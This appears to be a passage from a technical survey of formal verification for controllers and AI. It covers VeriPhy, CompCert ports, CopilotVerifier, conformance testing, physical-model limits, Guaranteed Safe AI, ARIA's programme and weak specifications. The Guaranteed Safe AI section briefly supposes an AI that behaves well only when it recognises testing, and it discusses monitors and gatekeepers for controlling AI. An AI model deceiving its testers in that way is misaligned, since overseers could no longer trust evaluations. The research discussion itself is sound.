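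The CakeML program interacts with its environment through six external functions, which read the constants, read the sensors, get a command from the untrusted controller, send a command, check for a stop request and report a violation. The user writes these functions in C, and about 150 lines of HOL4 specify what they must do. The proof that the CakeML program refines the checking program assumes that the functions meet this specification. The proof covers every program that VeriPhy generates, so users need not repeat it for their own models.

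The CakeML compiler's correctness theorem extends the result to machine code. The team has run the code on a small robot and, according to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, in the simulator AirSim. They also generated programs for a train controller and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration.

### The final theorem and its trusted base

VeriPhy's final theorem states that the machine code ends in a safe state under these conditions:

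- A user has proved the model safe in KeYmaera X.
- The initial state satisfies the model's assumptions.
- The loop ends because of a stop request and not because a check of the plant has failed.
- The program does not run out of memory.
- The sensors report the true values, and the drivers and other external functions behave as specified.
- The assumptions of the CakeML compiler's own theorem hold.

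The theorem is about the state in which the loop ends. Because a stop request may come after any cycle, the theorem effectively covers the state after every cycle. If the program runs out of memory, it exits with an error, and the theorem does not cover what the motors do next.

The theorem assumes exact sensor readings, which real hardware cannot provide. The robot's distance sensor, for example, can be off by 3 cm. Bohrer and colleagues note that wider intervals could represent this error, which would make use of the third outcome.

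They also list what users have to trust without proof:

- **The provers.** The cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL have about 12,000 lines, and someone translated definitions from one to the other by hand. An error in Isabelle/HOL's core matters less, because a false safety proof would also have to get past KeYmaera X.
- **The parser.** A hand-written program reads the proofs that KeYmaera X exports. Users can compare the conclusion it prints with the theorem they expect.
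- **The arithmetic solvers.** Solvers that produce checkable proofs exist, but they are too slow for problems of this size.
- **Memory isolation.** The untrusted controller must not be able to change the monitor's memory.

### What a verified compiler guarantees

The theorem for a verified compiler is also a refinement theorem, with the source program as the model. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, is a well-known example. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert used coding agents to port CompCert's core to Lean in about six weeks. The port's theorem states that if the compiler turns a C program into an assembly program, every observable behaviour of the assembly program matches a behaviour of the C program.

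The guarantee ends as soon as the C program does something undefined. For example, adding 42 to a signed 32-bit integer is undefined in C if the integer is above 2,147,483,605, because the result does not fit. A controller written in C therefore needs a separate proof that it never does anything undefined.

The theorem also covers only the steps from a syntax tree, a data structure that represents the C program after parsing, to a similar structure for assembly code. The parser, the assembler and the linker, which joins the pieces of a program together, therefore have to be trusted.

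A part of the compiler can go without its own correctness proof if a verified checker examines each of its results. CompCert takes this approach with its register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's fast internal storage.

### Other routes from a proof to code

Carnegie Mellon University's *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017) describes a tool that also starts from KeYmaera X's monitors but aims for very fast code. It applies rewrite rules to the monitor's formula until it can output the result as C. Each rule preserves the formula's meaning over the real numbers, and the finished code uses intervals of floating-point numbers. The team deployed the technology on a ground robot, a car, an unmanned helicopter, a quadcopter and a self-driving truck. However, Bohrer and colleagues point out that the proof does not cover the conversion to interval arithmetic or the compilation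 to machine code.

ROSCoq extracts programs from Coq, and an unverified layer of code passes messages between the extracted program and the robot's motors. Users have to trust that layer, the extraction tool, and the functional language's compiler and runtime (the supporting code that manages memory while the program runs).

Lean needs no separate extraction step, because people can compile the same definitions that their theorems are about, as Rashid did. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) takes this approach for a program that learns the rules of an unknown system by asking questions about it. If someone introduces a bug that violates a proved property, Lean rejects the proof.

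Lean's mathematical library defines a set by a condition for membership, and a program cannot go through the members of such a set one by one. Mascherbauer and Aichernig therefore used lists in the program and proved how the lists correspond to the library's sets. About three-quarters of their 2,400 lines are proofs.

Users still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime. Wang and colleagues compare what users must trust in the two versions of CompCert. The Rocq version depends on Rocq's kernel and extraction, and on OCaml's compiler and runtime. The Lean version depends on Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime. Lean produces C code, so building this verified C compiler also requires an unverified one. *FloatLib* (2026), a Lean library for floating-point arithmetic, has a similar limit. Its proofs cover mathematical models of the processor's operations but not the actual machine instructions.

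### CopilotVerifier

Translation validation checks a compiler's output each time it runs, instead of verifying the compiler once for all programs. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, apply it to Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental aircraft and rovers. Copilot turns a short specification into C code, and CopilotVerifier proves that the two behave the same way. The team built the verifier in just under a year, whereas the first version of CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years.

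Their example is a thermostat that switches the heating on when the average of the last five temperatures falls below 18 °C, and off when it rises above 21 °C. The specification treats the temperatures as an infinite sequence. The C program has room for only five, so it overwrites the oldest value each time and keeps an index of where the sequence now begins. CopilotVerifier has to prove that:

1. The five stored values match the specification at the start.
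2. If they match before a step, they match after it.
3. In every step, both versions raise the same alarms with the same values.

Together these facts establish a bisimulation, meaning each version can match every step of the other. The thermostat needs 5 small proofs for the start and 44 for a step, and an automatic solver finds them all. Thirty of the proofs show that the program never reads or writes outside its array.

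CopilotVerifier also exposed errors in Copilot's compiler. The function signum should return 0 for an input of 0, but the generated C code returned 1. Other errors involved unsafe memory access, and the developers have fixed all the ones that Scott and colleagues mention.

CopilotVerifier's trusted base includes the solver, the tool's models of Copilot and of compiled C code, and the C compiler Clang. The tool checks Clang's output at the lowest optimisation setting, so users who deploy code compiled at a higher setting must trust Clang to optimise it correctly. The proof also does not cover the functions that respond to alarms, and it assumes that they do not alter the monitor's memory.

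By default, CopilotVerifier checks only that the specification and the C code apply the same floating-point operations in the same order, not that the results match real-number arithmetic. If rounding changes the average from 17.9999 to 18.0, both versions fail to switch the heating on, and the proof still succeeds. The method can also reject correct code. For example, when a specification divides 150 by 255, Clang may calculate the result in advance, and the solver then cannot prove that the two versions agree.

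### The monitors on NASA's drones

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors that Scott and colleagues verified in this way. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying them, the team supplied three kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The C code does what the Copilot specification states | Proof by CopilotVerifier |
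| The monitors use a bounded amount of time and memory | Randomised tests and memory measurements |
| The monitors do not crash or raise exceptions | Randomised tests |

Only the first claim covers every possible input. The timing tests measured how long the monitors took on the inputs the team tried, but a rare combination of readings could take longer. Proving the response time would require a model of the processor and the drone's other software. The existing proof also does not establish that the specification describes every dangerous mode change.

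### Conformance testing

When nobody has proved that a program refines its model, engineers can use conformance testing, in which they run both on the same inputs and compare the results. This takes much less work than a proof, and it can include parts of a system that no proof covers.

McCann used random testing to connect the Rocq model of an agent platform with the software that runs the platform. That software is written in Elixir, so McCann rewrote the model's rules as a 148-line Elixir program to serve as a reference. A test generator then produced random sequences of requests, with random trust levels and permissions. McCann tested seven properties with 10,000 random inputs each. One property was that the reference and the platform always agree on whether to allow a request.

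They disagreed on the 188th input. An agent had asked to run a command and had the necessary permission, but the platform refused. One part of the platform called this permission "compute.exec", while the list of valid permissions contained only "compute.code.execute". Each part worked correctly by itself, so earlier tests of the separate parts had missed the problem. The defect was on the safe side because it blocked a permitted action. After McCann corrected the list, the tests found no further disagreements.

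Such a result supports a statistical claim. If 10,000 independent random inputs produce no disagreement, one can be 95% confident that the two programs disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from the same generator. On a platform that handles a million similar requests a day, that rate would allow up to 300 wrong decisions a day. Using the total of 70,000 in this calculation would be misleading, because the seven properties are about different things.

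The claim holds only for inputs like those the generator produces. A defect that affects one random input in a million has a 99% chance of escaping 10,000 tests, but an agent that keeps trying different ways to complete its task might find it quickly. Comparing the platform with the reference also cannot reveal an error that they share.

McCann is inconsistent about what the tests covered. The method description includes a comparison with the running platform, where the defect appeared, but the list of limitations says the tests did not cover the platform directly. McCann also equates this evidence with the standard behind seL4's published verification claims, but the evidence is weaker because seL4 has a proof that its code meets the specification.

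Other Lean projects rely on similar tests. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) names two unproved assumptions about how closely its model matches a real virtual machine, and supports them only by comparing results. Wang and colleagues compared their Lean compiler with the original CompCert on 18,807 programs at one optimisation setting and got identical intermediate code each time. Their compiler has its own correctness proof, so the tests only need to support the claim that the port is faithful to the original.

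Testing can amount to a proof when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. McCann's model has 14 kinds of request and eight permissions. The permissions can form 256 sets, which gives 3,584 combinations of request and permission set for each trust level. If a decision depends on nothing else, a program could test every combination in less time than 10,000 random tests per trust level would take. Agreement on every combination would prove that the two programs always make the same decision.

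## When the physical world departs from the model

A safety proof assumes a model of the physical system. Engineers cannot prove how a floor, a motor or a passer-by will behave by comparing the outputs of two programs. For the corridor robot, the model is the equation d′ = −v, which implies that the obstacle stays still, the wheels do not slip and the robot moves at exactly the commanded speed. If a trolley rolls towards the robot, the equation no longer holds, so the theorem is still true but does not show that the robot is safe.

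Engineers could try to derive the equation from more basic facts, such as the torque of the motors and the friction of the tyres, but someone would still have to measure those. Any such derivation starts from statements about physical objects, which no proof assistant can check. Engineers can reduce the risk by proving safety under weaker assumptions, measuring the plant before deployment, and checking the assumptions while the system runs.

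### Weaker assumptions

A weaker assumption allows more behaviour, so it is more likely to be true of the real machine. Suppose the corridor robot's motors can miss the commanded speed by up to D. The equation becomes d′ = −(v + w), where the disturbance w can be anything from −D to D while the robot drives and is 0 while it stands still. In ε seconds the robot now covers at most ε(V + D), so the earlier proof still works if the robot may drive only when d ≥ ε(V + D). With D = 2 cm/s, the threshold rises from 5.5 cm to 5.94 cm.

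Wider limits reduce performance more. A robot that brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry floor needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the floor may be wet and the engineers can count on only 3 m/s², the robot must always keep 66.7 metres free ahead, even on dry days.

Some disturbances make the original property impossible to guarantee. If obstacles can move, no threshold keeps d ≥ 0, because an obstacle can run into a robot that is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues' passive safety therefore requires a positive distance only while the robot is moving.

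### Measurement before deployment

Someone has to find out how large the disturbances are. Bohrer and colleagues report that their robot's distance readings are off by at most 3 cm, depending on temperature and voltage, and that a control cycle takes between 180 and 220 milliseconds. They set ε to 220 milliseconds, the longest cycle observed, but longer cycles may be possible. Most of the cycle is spent communicating with the distance sensor through a Python driver, and a busy processor could delay this further.

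The sensor also detects only about 94% of obstacles. An extra margin of a few centimetres doesn't help with the rest, because the sensor reports free space where those obstacles are.

A simulation that uses the same equations as the proof cannot replace measurement. Jäger and colleagues' robot, for example, stayed within a metre of its path in thousands of simulated runs but strayed from it by more than 11 metres in reality.

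### Plant monitors

A plant monitor compares successive sensor readings with the model while the system runs. It complements the monitor for proposed actions.

The obvious check for the corridor robot would be d⁺ = d − vt⁺, where d⁺ is the new distance reading and t⁺ is the time since the last decision. Real sensors are never that exact, so this check would fail almost every time. ModelPlex instead uses two conditions from the safety proof, that the cycle is not too long and that the robot has room to keep driving until it ends:

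0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

Suppose the robot is 30 cm from a wall and drives at 25 cm/s for 0.2 seconds. The model predicts a distance of 25 cm, but the monitor accepts any reading of at least 0.5 cm, so a reading that is off by 3 cm does not cause a false alarm. KeYmaera X proves that if the command and the new readings both pass their checks, the loop invariant d ≥ 0 holds again.

With this tolerance, the monitor can also miss real departures from the model. A reading of 10 cm would pass, although it suggests that something has moved 15 cm towards the robot. A reading of 200 cm would pass too, so the monitor cannot catch a sensor's failure to detect a wall. Passing the check shows that the robot is in a safe state now, if the reading is correct. For the next cycle, the proof relies on the model again.

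The alarm can therefore come too late. Suppose the same robot is 30 cm from a trolley that approaches at 1 m/s. After 0.2 seconds the gap is 5 cm, which passes the plant check. The controller now has to stop the robot, because 5 cm is below its threshold for driving. The trolley covers the remaining distance in 0.05 seconds, before the robot takes its next reading.

Even an earlier alarm may not help, because the fallback's safety proof relies on the same model of the plant. Bohrer and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee the fallback's safety once the physical assumptions fail. Their software then leaves the control loop and returns control to the user's code, which may attempt an unverified recovery.

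To guarantee recovery after an alarm, engineers need a second proof whose weaker assumptions still hold, and the alarm must come while the system is in that proof's recoverable set. Raising the alarm in time is especially difficult for assumptions about emergencies. For example, a robot may detect that the floor is wet only when it brakes. If it is then moving at 20 m/s and is 42 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall, because it needs 66.7 metres to stop.

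### VeriPhy's robot experiment

Bohrer and colleagues tested their monitors on a GoPiGo3, a small robot with a Raspberry Pi computer, two motors and a laser distance sensor. The robot started at rest 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. They tried two untrusted controllers: a correct one that drives at the chosen speed while that is safe and then stops, and a faulty one that jumps to full speed near the obstacle.

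The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The takeover came below the 5.5 cm threshold for driving, but this is consistent with the model because the robot makes only one decision per cycle and can travel up to 5.5 cm between decisions. The final gap was slightly smaller than the sensor's maximum error of 3 cm, so the margin was small.

They also simulated sensor errors and an obstacle that deliberately moves into the robot:

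| Test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct controller, stationary obstacle | Real robot | The robot stops close to the obstacle |
| Faulty controller, stationary obstacle | Real robot and simulation | The monitor rejects the unsafe speed and the fallback stops the robot |
| Obstacle moves away | Real robot | The robot follows and stops near the obstacle's final position |
| Obstacle approaches | Real robot | The robot stops before it reaches the obstacle |
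| Small sensor disturbance | Simulation | The plant monitor accepts the readings and the robot stays safe |
| Large sensor disturbance | Simulation | The plant monitor reports a violation and the fallback takes over |
| Malicious obstacle | Simulation | The plant monitor reports a violation and the fallback takes over, but a collision follows |

The paper is inconsistent about the simulated violations. According to the text, the fallback ensured safety in simulation, but according to the plot's caption, the environment caused a collision. A collision is to be expected, since stopping cannot protect a robot from an obstacle that keeps moving toward it.

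Bohrer and colleagues argue that the absence of excessive false alarms also supports the model. That is reasonable for the conditions they tested, but they plot one run for each case and do not estimate a failure rate, so the experiment does not show how often the model would fail under other conditions.

### A temperature controller without a safe default

A ground robot can usually stop when something goes wrong, but some machines have no command that is safe in every state. In *Safe Temperature Regulation*, Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues verified a controller that must keep the air temperature in a heated box between two limits. In each cycle the controller turns the heater on or off, and leaving it in either state for too long takes the temperature past one of the limits.

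Let h be the temperature of the heater, c that of the air and r that of the room. The model is

K·h′ = P − g(h − c)

L·c′ = g(h − c) − k(c − r)

Here P is the heater's power, which is 0 when the heater is off. K and L are the heat capacities of the heater and the air, g determines how fast heat passes from the heater to the air, and k determines how fast it passes from the air to the room.

The difficulty is that a hot heater keeps warming the air after the controller has switched it off. The air stops warming when c′ = 0, which happens at the balance temperature

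c = (gh + kr)/(g + k).

In one of the parameter sets that Isasa and colleagues obtained by calibration, g is 0.22 and k is 0.16. With these values, a heater at 50 °C in a room at 20 °C would balance the air at about 37.4 °C, and a heater at 55 °C would balance it at 40.3 °C. If the heater is at 55 °C, the air is at 37.7 °C and the upper limit is 37.75 °C, switching the heater off would not prevent a violation, and the air would pass the limit in less than two seconds.

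The invariant therefore requires the balance temperature to be no higher than the upper limit while the air is warming, and no lower than the lower limit while it is cooling. The controller may turn the heater on only if the balance temperature would still be low enough after a full cycle of heating, and may turn it off only if that temperature would still be high enough after a full cycle of cooling. Both tests reduce to comparing the heater's temperature with a fixed threshold.

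Isasa and colleagues discovered several of their assumptions only when they tried to complete the proof, partly because KeYmaera X produced counterexamples. One was that the heater gets hotter as soon as it is switched on. A weak heater can lose heat to the air faster than it produces it, and so cool down while it is on. The final theorem requires a minimum power. With the parameters above, a room at 20 °C and limits of 36.5 and 37.75 °C, the minimum is about 3.1 watts. The heater in their experiment delivers about 18.9 watts.

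The controller must also always have a permitted action, so the highest heater temperature at which it may heat must be at least the lowest at which it may switch off. The model also assumes that the room temperature is constant and that the air starts no colder than the room, so the theorem does not cover a box that must stay cooler than its surroundings.

The controller was tested on an incubator, an insulated box with a heater and a fan. The air temperature is the average of two sensor readings. No sensor measures the heater's temperature, so the software estimates it with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with measurements. The filter uses the same model as the proof, so an error in the model affects both the controller's thresholds and the estimated temperature that the controller compares with them.

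To test the limits, the controller heated for as long as the rules allowed and then cooled for as long as they allowed. There were four runs, each with different parameters:

| Parameters | Highest heater temperature for heating | Lowest heater temperature for switching off | Did the air stay within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First calibrated set | 49.47 °C | 49.17 °C | Yes |
| Second calibrated set | 57.56 °C | 56.75 °C | Yes |
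| Second set with the air's heat capacity nearly doubled | 58.02 °C | 57.22 °C | Yes |
| First set with the heat loss to the room increased by half | 55.92 °C | 55.24 °C | No |

Both calibrated parameter sets fit the measurements well, although their thresholds are about 8 °C apart, so a good fit did not determine the true parameters. The controller worked with either set, probably because the filter's estimate of the heater temperature shifted along with the thresholds.

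The third result is not very surprising, because the air's heat capacity does not appear in the formula for either threshold. The small difference between the thresholds in the second and third runs probably comes from a different room temperature. In the fourth run, the controller overestimated how quickly the box loses heat and so allowed the heater to get hotter. Isasa and colleagues attribute this error to the filter, whose estimate of the heater temperature no longer fitted the model.

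They conclude that the controller is surprisingly robust to modelling errors. Four runs of about ten minutes each are limited evidence for this, and the run that failed had an error in the parameter that most affects the thresholds. They also write that the proof means runtime safety checks are no longer strictly necessary, though they could add a margin. The failed run is a good reason to include them. However, a plant monitor could not respond to every alarm with the same command, since switching the heater off helps only if the air is in danger of getting too hot.

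### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want comparable guarantees for AI systems whose surroundings are much harder to model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers equip such systems with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
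- A **verifier** proves that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's other components, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other people. The specification would contain traffic rules and limits on physical harm. The verifier can treat the AI as a black box and examine only its outputs.

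They argue mainly that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI. Testers may miss a rare failure, conditions may change after deployment, and a deceptive system may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

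Where feasible, the world model should over-approximate the world, meaning that it includes everything that could happen and possibly more. It need not predict exactly what will happen. For example, a model that lets pedestrians walk in any direction at up to 3 m/s covers a pedestrian who turns round without warning. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of nondeterminism for people and other complex systems, because an accurate model of human behaviour might be impossible to understand.

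The proposal allows AI to help build a model where people cannot write a good one by hand. A model that usually predicts well may still be unsuitable for a safety proof. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors in observations, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues want either audits of learned models by human experts or formal proofs that the models are sound abstractions of physical laws, and they describe the second option as very ambitious.

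They also suggest including uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most q in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. This bound weakens quickly as n grows. If q is one in a million and the system takes ten steps per second, the guaranteed probability for a full day is only about 42%. The real probability of staying safe may be much higher than the proof establishes, since an error in the model does not always cause harm.

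### The objections

The most detailed argument against the proposal has five premises:

1. Proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, so a proof about a physical system is only as good as an approximate model of it.
2. The most serious threats from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which are too complex to model accurately enough.
3. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the current state of the world, which nobody can collect.
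4. AI will not solve these modelling problems until it is so capable that the help comes too late.
5. People cannot easily check that a proof describes the machine in front of them, so they would need continuous inspections as well.

Critics conclude that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term, though they accept that it helps find faults in software, including that of spacecraft and self-driving cars. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* attributes some such objections to misunderstandings of the proposal and others to genuine disagreement and uncertainty about the facts.

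Both sides accept the first premise, since Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantees relative to a world model, but they disagree about whether the model can be good enough. Over-approximation is a strong reply when physics limits the possible harm, as it does for a robot among pedestrians. It works less well for a chatbot, because the verifier can hardly prove any answer harmless if the model allows readers to do anything with it, and someone must justify any limits the model places on what readers do.

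Critics of verifying the safety of synthetic DNA point out that predicting whether a new sequence could ever harm a person would require biological knowledge far beyond what anyone has. Defenders reply that they want to verify something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both kinds of verification. In one passage they propose synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a machine could come close to this by checking each order against a list. In another they propose to verify that the risk of harmful applications of a given sequence stays below a bound. The objection is much stronger against this second proposal because it requires a model of what the sequence could do.

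The third premise leaves out the fact that a proof often needs less data than a simulation. For example, a mass on a frictionless spring conserves energy, so a bound on its starting energy is enough to limit how far it can ever move, without calculating its path. But nobody knows a comparable invariant for the effect of a virus on a human body.

On the fourth premise, AI has already made proofs much easier to find. Critics expected some of this, but they were mainly concerned about the models and the data. Better proof search does not measure a floor's friction or reveal an unknown biological mechanism, though AI may also speed up the research that does.

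A buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser without knowing whether the machine in the laboratory has the circuits described in the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, which could help if people can trust the manufacturer. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less opportunity to inspect the hardware it runs on.

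### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model only shifts the safety problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough, and would rather researchers spent the time identifying what could go wrong and why.

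In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds presents personal views and supports formal verification as one part of a wider portfolio, but objects that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. That size is a serious problem for proofs about a network's weights, but it does not affect a proof that treats the network as an untrusted controller. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that developers cannot avoid the risks of general AI by using AI only to write verified software, because explicit software will not match machine learning at every task and a simple loop can turn a tool into an agent.

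Shifting the problem from checking the controller to checking a model of the physical world can be worthwhile if the model is easier to check. An engineer can measure a car's braking rate more easily than predict every decision of the neural network that drives it. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point with chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. The advantage disappears where nobody knows the rules, as with the effects of a persuasive message on millions of readers.

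Dalrymple and colleagues give two further replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an AI needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge might also take a form that people cannot inspect. The second reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make them more likely to be true.

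They also propose to monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and to switch to a trustworthy backup if any appear. A self-driving car cannot safely turn off its controller on a motorway, so the backup must bring it to a safe state. In their example, the backup has a more limited specification and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings, which addresses the risk that it may depend on the same faulty model. Developers could also approve an AI for a limited period and require a new verification before it continues.

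Runtime checks are currently the most practical part of this programme. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that runtime monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated use in production. However, its guarantees cover only one step or a short period. They suit a car whose sensors can detect an unexpected obstacle while there is still room to stop. They offer less protection when the evidence arrives long after the harmful action, as when an AI helps someone make a pathogen whose effects appear weeks later.

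### ARIA's change of course

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas is probably Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, designed it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

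ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), ARIA planned to give the machine-learning funds to a single major research effort. It also broadened that strand's goals beyond proved bounds to include estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided they incorporated adversarial training.

ARIA later stopped the selection for the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected over the previous year. The programme had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop AI that could use its mathematical tools, but Dalrymple now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear soon without that investment. ARIA decided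 instead to expand the tools and extend them from physical control systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. One reason for starting with information technology was that researchers get results there faster, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly. Another was that AI lets more people carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.

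In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, its new director, Ammann, confirms the change and reports that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for machine learning to the mathematical tools. Ammann adds that the direction also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

These decisions do not settle the dispute over world models. ARIA's stated reasons concern the pace of AI progress, the urgency of cybersecurity and the prospects for international agreement. Ammann treats richer physical systems as a later goal, and a sceptic might still see the initial focus on software as a sign that physical systems are harder to model. The programme has kept that goal, however, and still plans for systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. It also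 aims for monitors that check whether observations agree with the model of the environment.

Ammann also lists some of the critics' concerns as open problems, such as how to give someone who receives a proof good reason to believe that it describes the actual system. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over more of the proof search. The programme therefore funds tools that help people examine both.

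## Weak specifications and faults found in verified software

Even when the model of the physical world is accurate and the proof is sound, a theorem may guarantee less than its readers assume. Verified software can also fail in parts the proof doesn't cover. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from servers, cryptography and other ordinary software, because little public data exists on verified controllers in long-term use.

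### Theorems that promise too little

In logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose one file of a robot's specification includes the assumption that the distance sensor is exact, and another that it always reads 3 cm too high. No robot satisfies both, so a proof assistant will accept a proof that the robot never hits a wall under these assumptions, even if its controller always drives at full speed.

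Vacuous specifications of this kind have reached deployed software. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues report in *IronSpec* that in January 2022 the company Notional Finance found a flaw in a verified smart contract, a program that handles money on a blockchain. The flaw would have let someone spend the same funds twice. Part of the specification was vacuous, so it did not rule out the faulty code, and manual inspection had missed the problem.

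A specification with consistent assumptions and a goal may still allow a robot that never moves, as Bohrer and Platzer showed with their car game.

A weak specification may also allow plain mistakes. Goldweber and colleagues give the example of a program that should sort a list of numbers. A beginner might require only that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. Given the list 1, 6, 7, 2, a program could return the list 1, 42, 100 or an empty list and still pass verification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Requiring the output to equal the input would be too strict, since no program could satisfy that unless the list was already in order.

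### The missing requirement in IronFleet

Experts make the same kind of omission in larger systems. IronFleet is a verified library that runs one program on several servers, so the service continues if one crashes. Its developers aimed to prove linearizability, which means that every request appears to take effect at a single moment between the request and the reply.

Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a client that receives no reply has to resend its request. Suppose a client asks the servers to add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. The servers do so, but the reply is lost and the client resends the request. Unless the servers detect the duplicate, the counter ends at 7 instead of 6. IronFleet's code detected duplicates by checking a sequence number for each client, but its specification did not require the code to detect them.

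In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) demonstrated a gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code. Their patch disabled duplicate detection, yet the patched library still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of IronFleet's example counter and used the verifier to prove that a single operation could change the counter to any value.

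IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission, that they do not take linearizability to include executing each request exactly once, and that the program running on the servers could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment explaining this to the source code. Under either definition, the original library did not give wrong results. The risk was that somebody would later remove the protection by mistake and the verifier would still report success. That risk is greater where coding agents rewrite verified programs and rely on the verifier to catch their errors.

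Repeated commands can also cause errors in robots, depending on the command. If a network delivers "set the speed to 10 cm/s" twice, the second copy has no effect, but a robot that receives "move forward 10 cm" twice travels 20 cm.

### Testing a specification

Engineers can test whether a specification matches what its author wanted, but they cannot prove it, because the author's intention is not a formal object. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and checks whether the rest still passes verification. When given the IronFleet function to alter, the tool found the missing requirement again after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function.

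Goldweber and colleagues' framework, IronSpec, mostly tests the specification itself, in three ways:

- An automatic checker flags any output that the specification leaves unconstrained.
- Developers write short proofs about particular cases, for example that the specification for sorting rejects an empty output for the input 1, 6, 7, 2.
- A mutation tool makes the specification slightly stricter and runs the existing proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the program does more than its specification requires.

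If a specification limits a robot to 30 cm/s, a mutation tool may find that the proof also succeeds with a limit of 25 cm/s. The developer then has to decide which limit was intended. Many such differences are harmless. The tool may also miss a mistake that appears in both the program and its specification.

With these methods, Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification faults in six verified systems, with at least one in each. The systems were a protocol for groups of blockchain validators, a solver for logical formulas, a consensus protocol called QBFT, a specification of Ethereum 2.0, the file server daisy-nfsd and an encryption library from Amazon Web Services (AWS). *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the ten faults allowed an incorrect program to pass verification.

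DafnyCert replaces such hints with evidence that anyone can recheck. For each permitted input x, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the specification allows. Silva and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| Specification | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong | Some input is permitted, and A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted x |
| Weak | A(x) has more than one member for some permitted x |
| Vacuous | No input is permitted |
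| Infeasible | A(x) is empty for some permitted x |

To show that a method's specification is strong, DafnyCert creates a small program that calls the method twice with equal inputs, then uses the Dafny verifier to try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny uses only the method's specification when it checks a call, so the proof can succeed only if the specification determines the result.

DafnyCert tests whether a specification is weak by looking for a second program that also passes verification and an input on which the two programs return different results. One method in its test set calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the whole method with "return 0", and Dafny accepts both versions. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step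 of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, 91.3% of them automatically, and found 587 strong specifications and 3,323 weak ones. This ratio is poor evidence of how common weak specifications are in general, because the larger benchmark deliberately included them. The errors in the existing labels are more informative. In one benchmark, human annotators had labeled 19 weak specifications as strong. In the other, a language model had produced the labels, and 252 of the 359 specifications it labeled strong in single-method files were weak.

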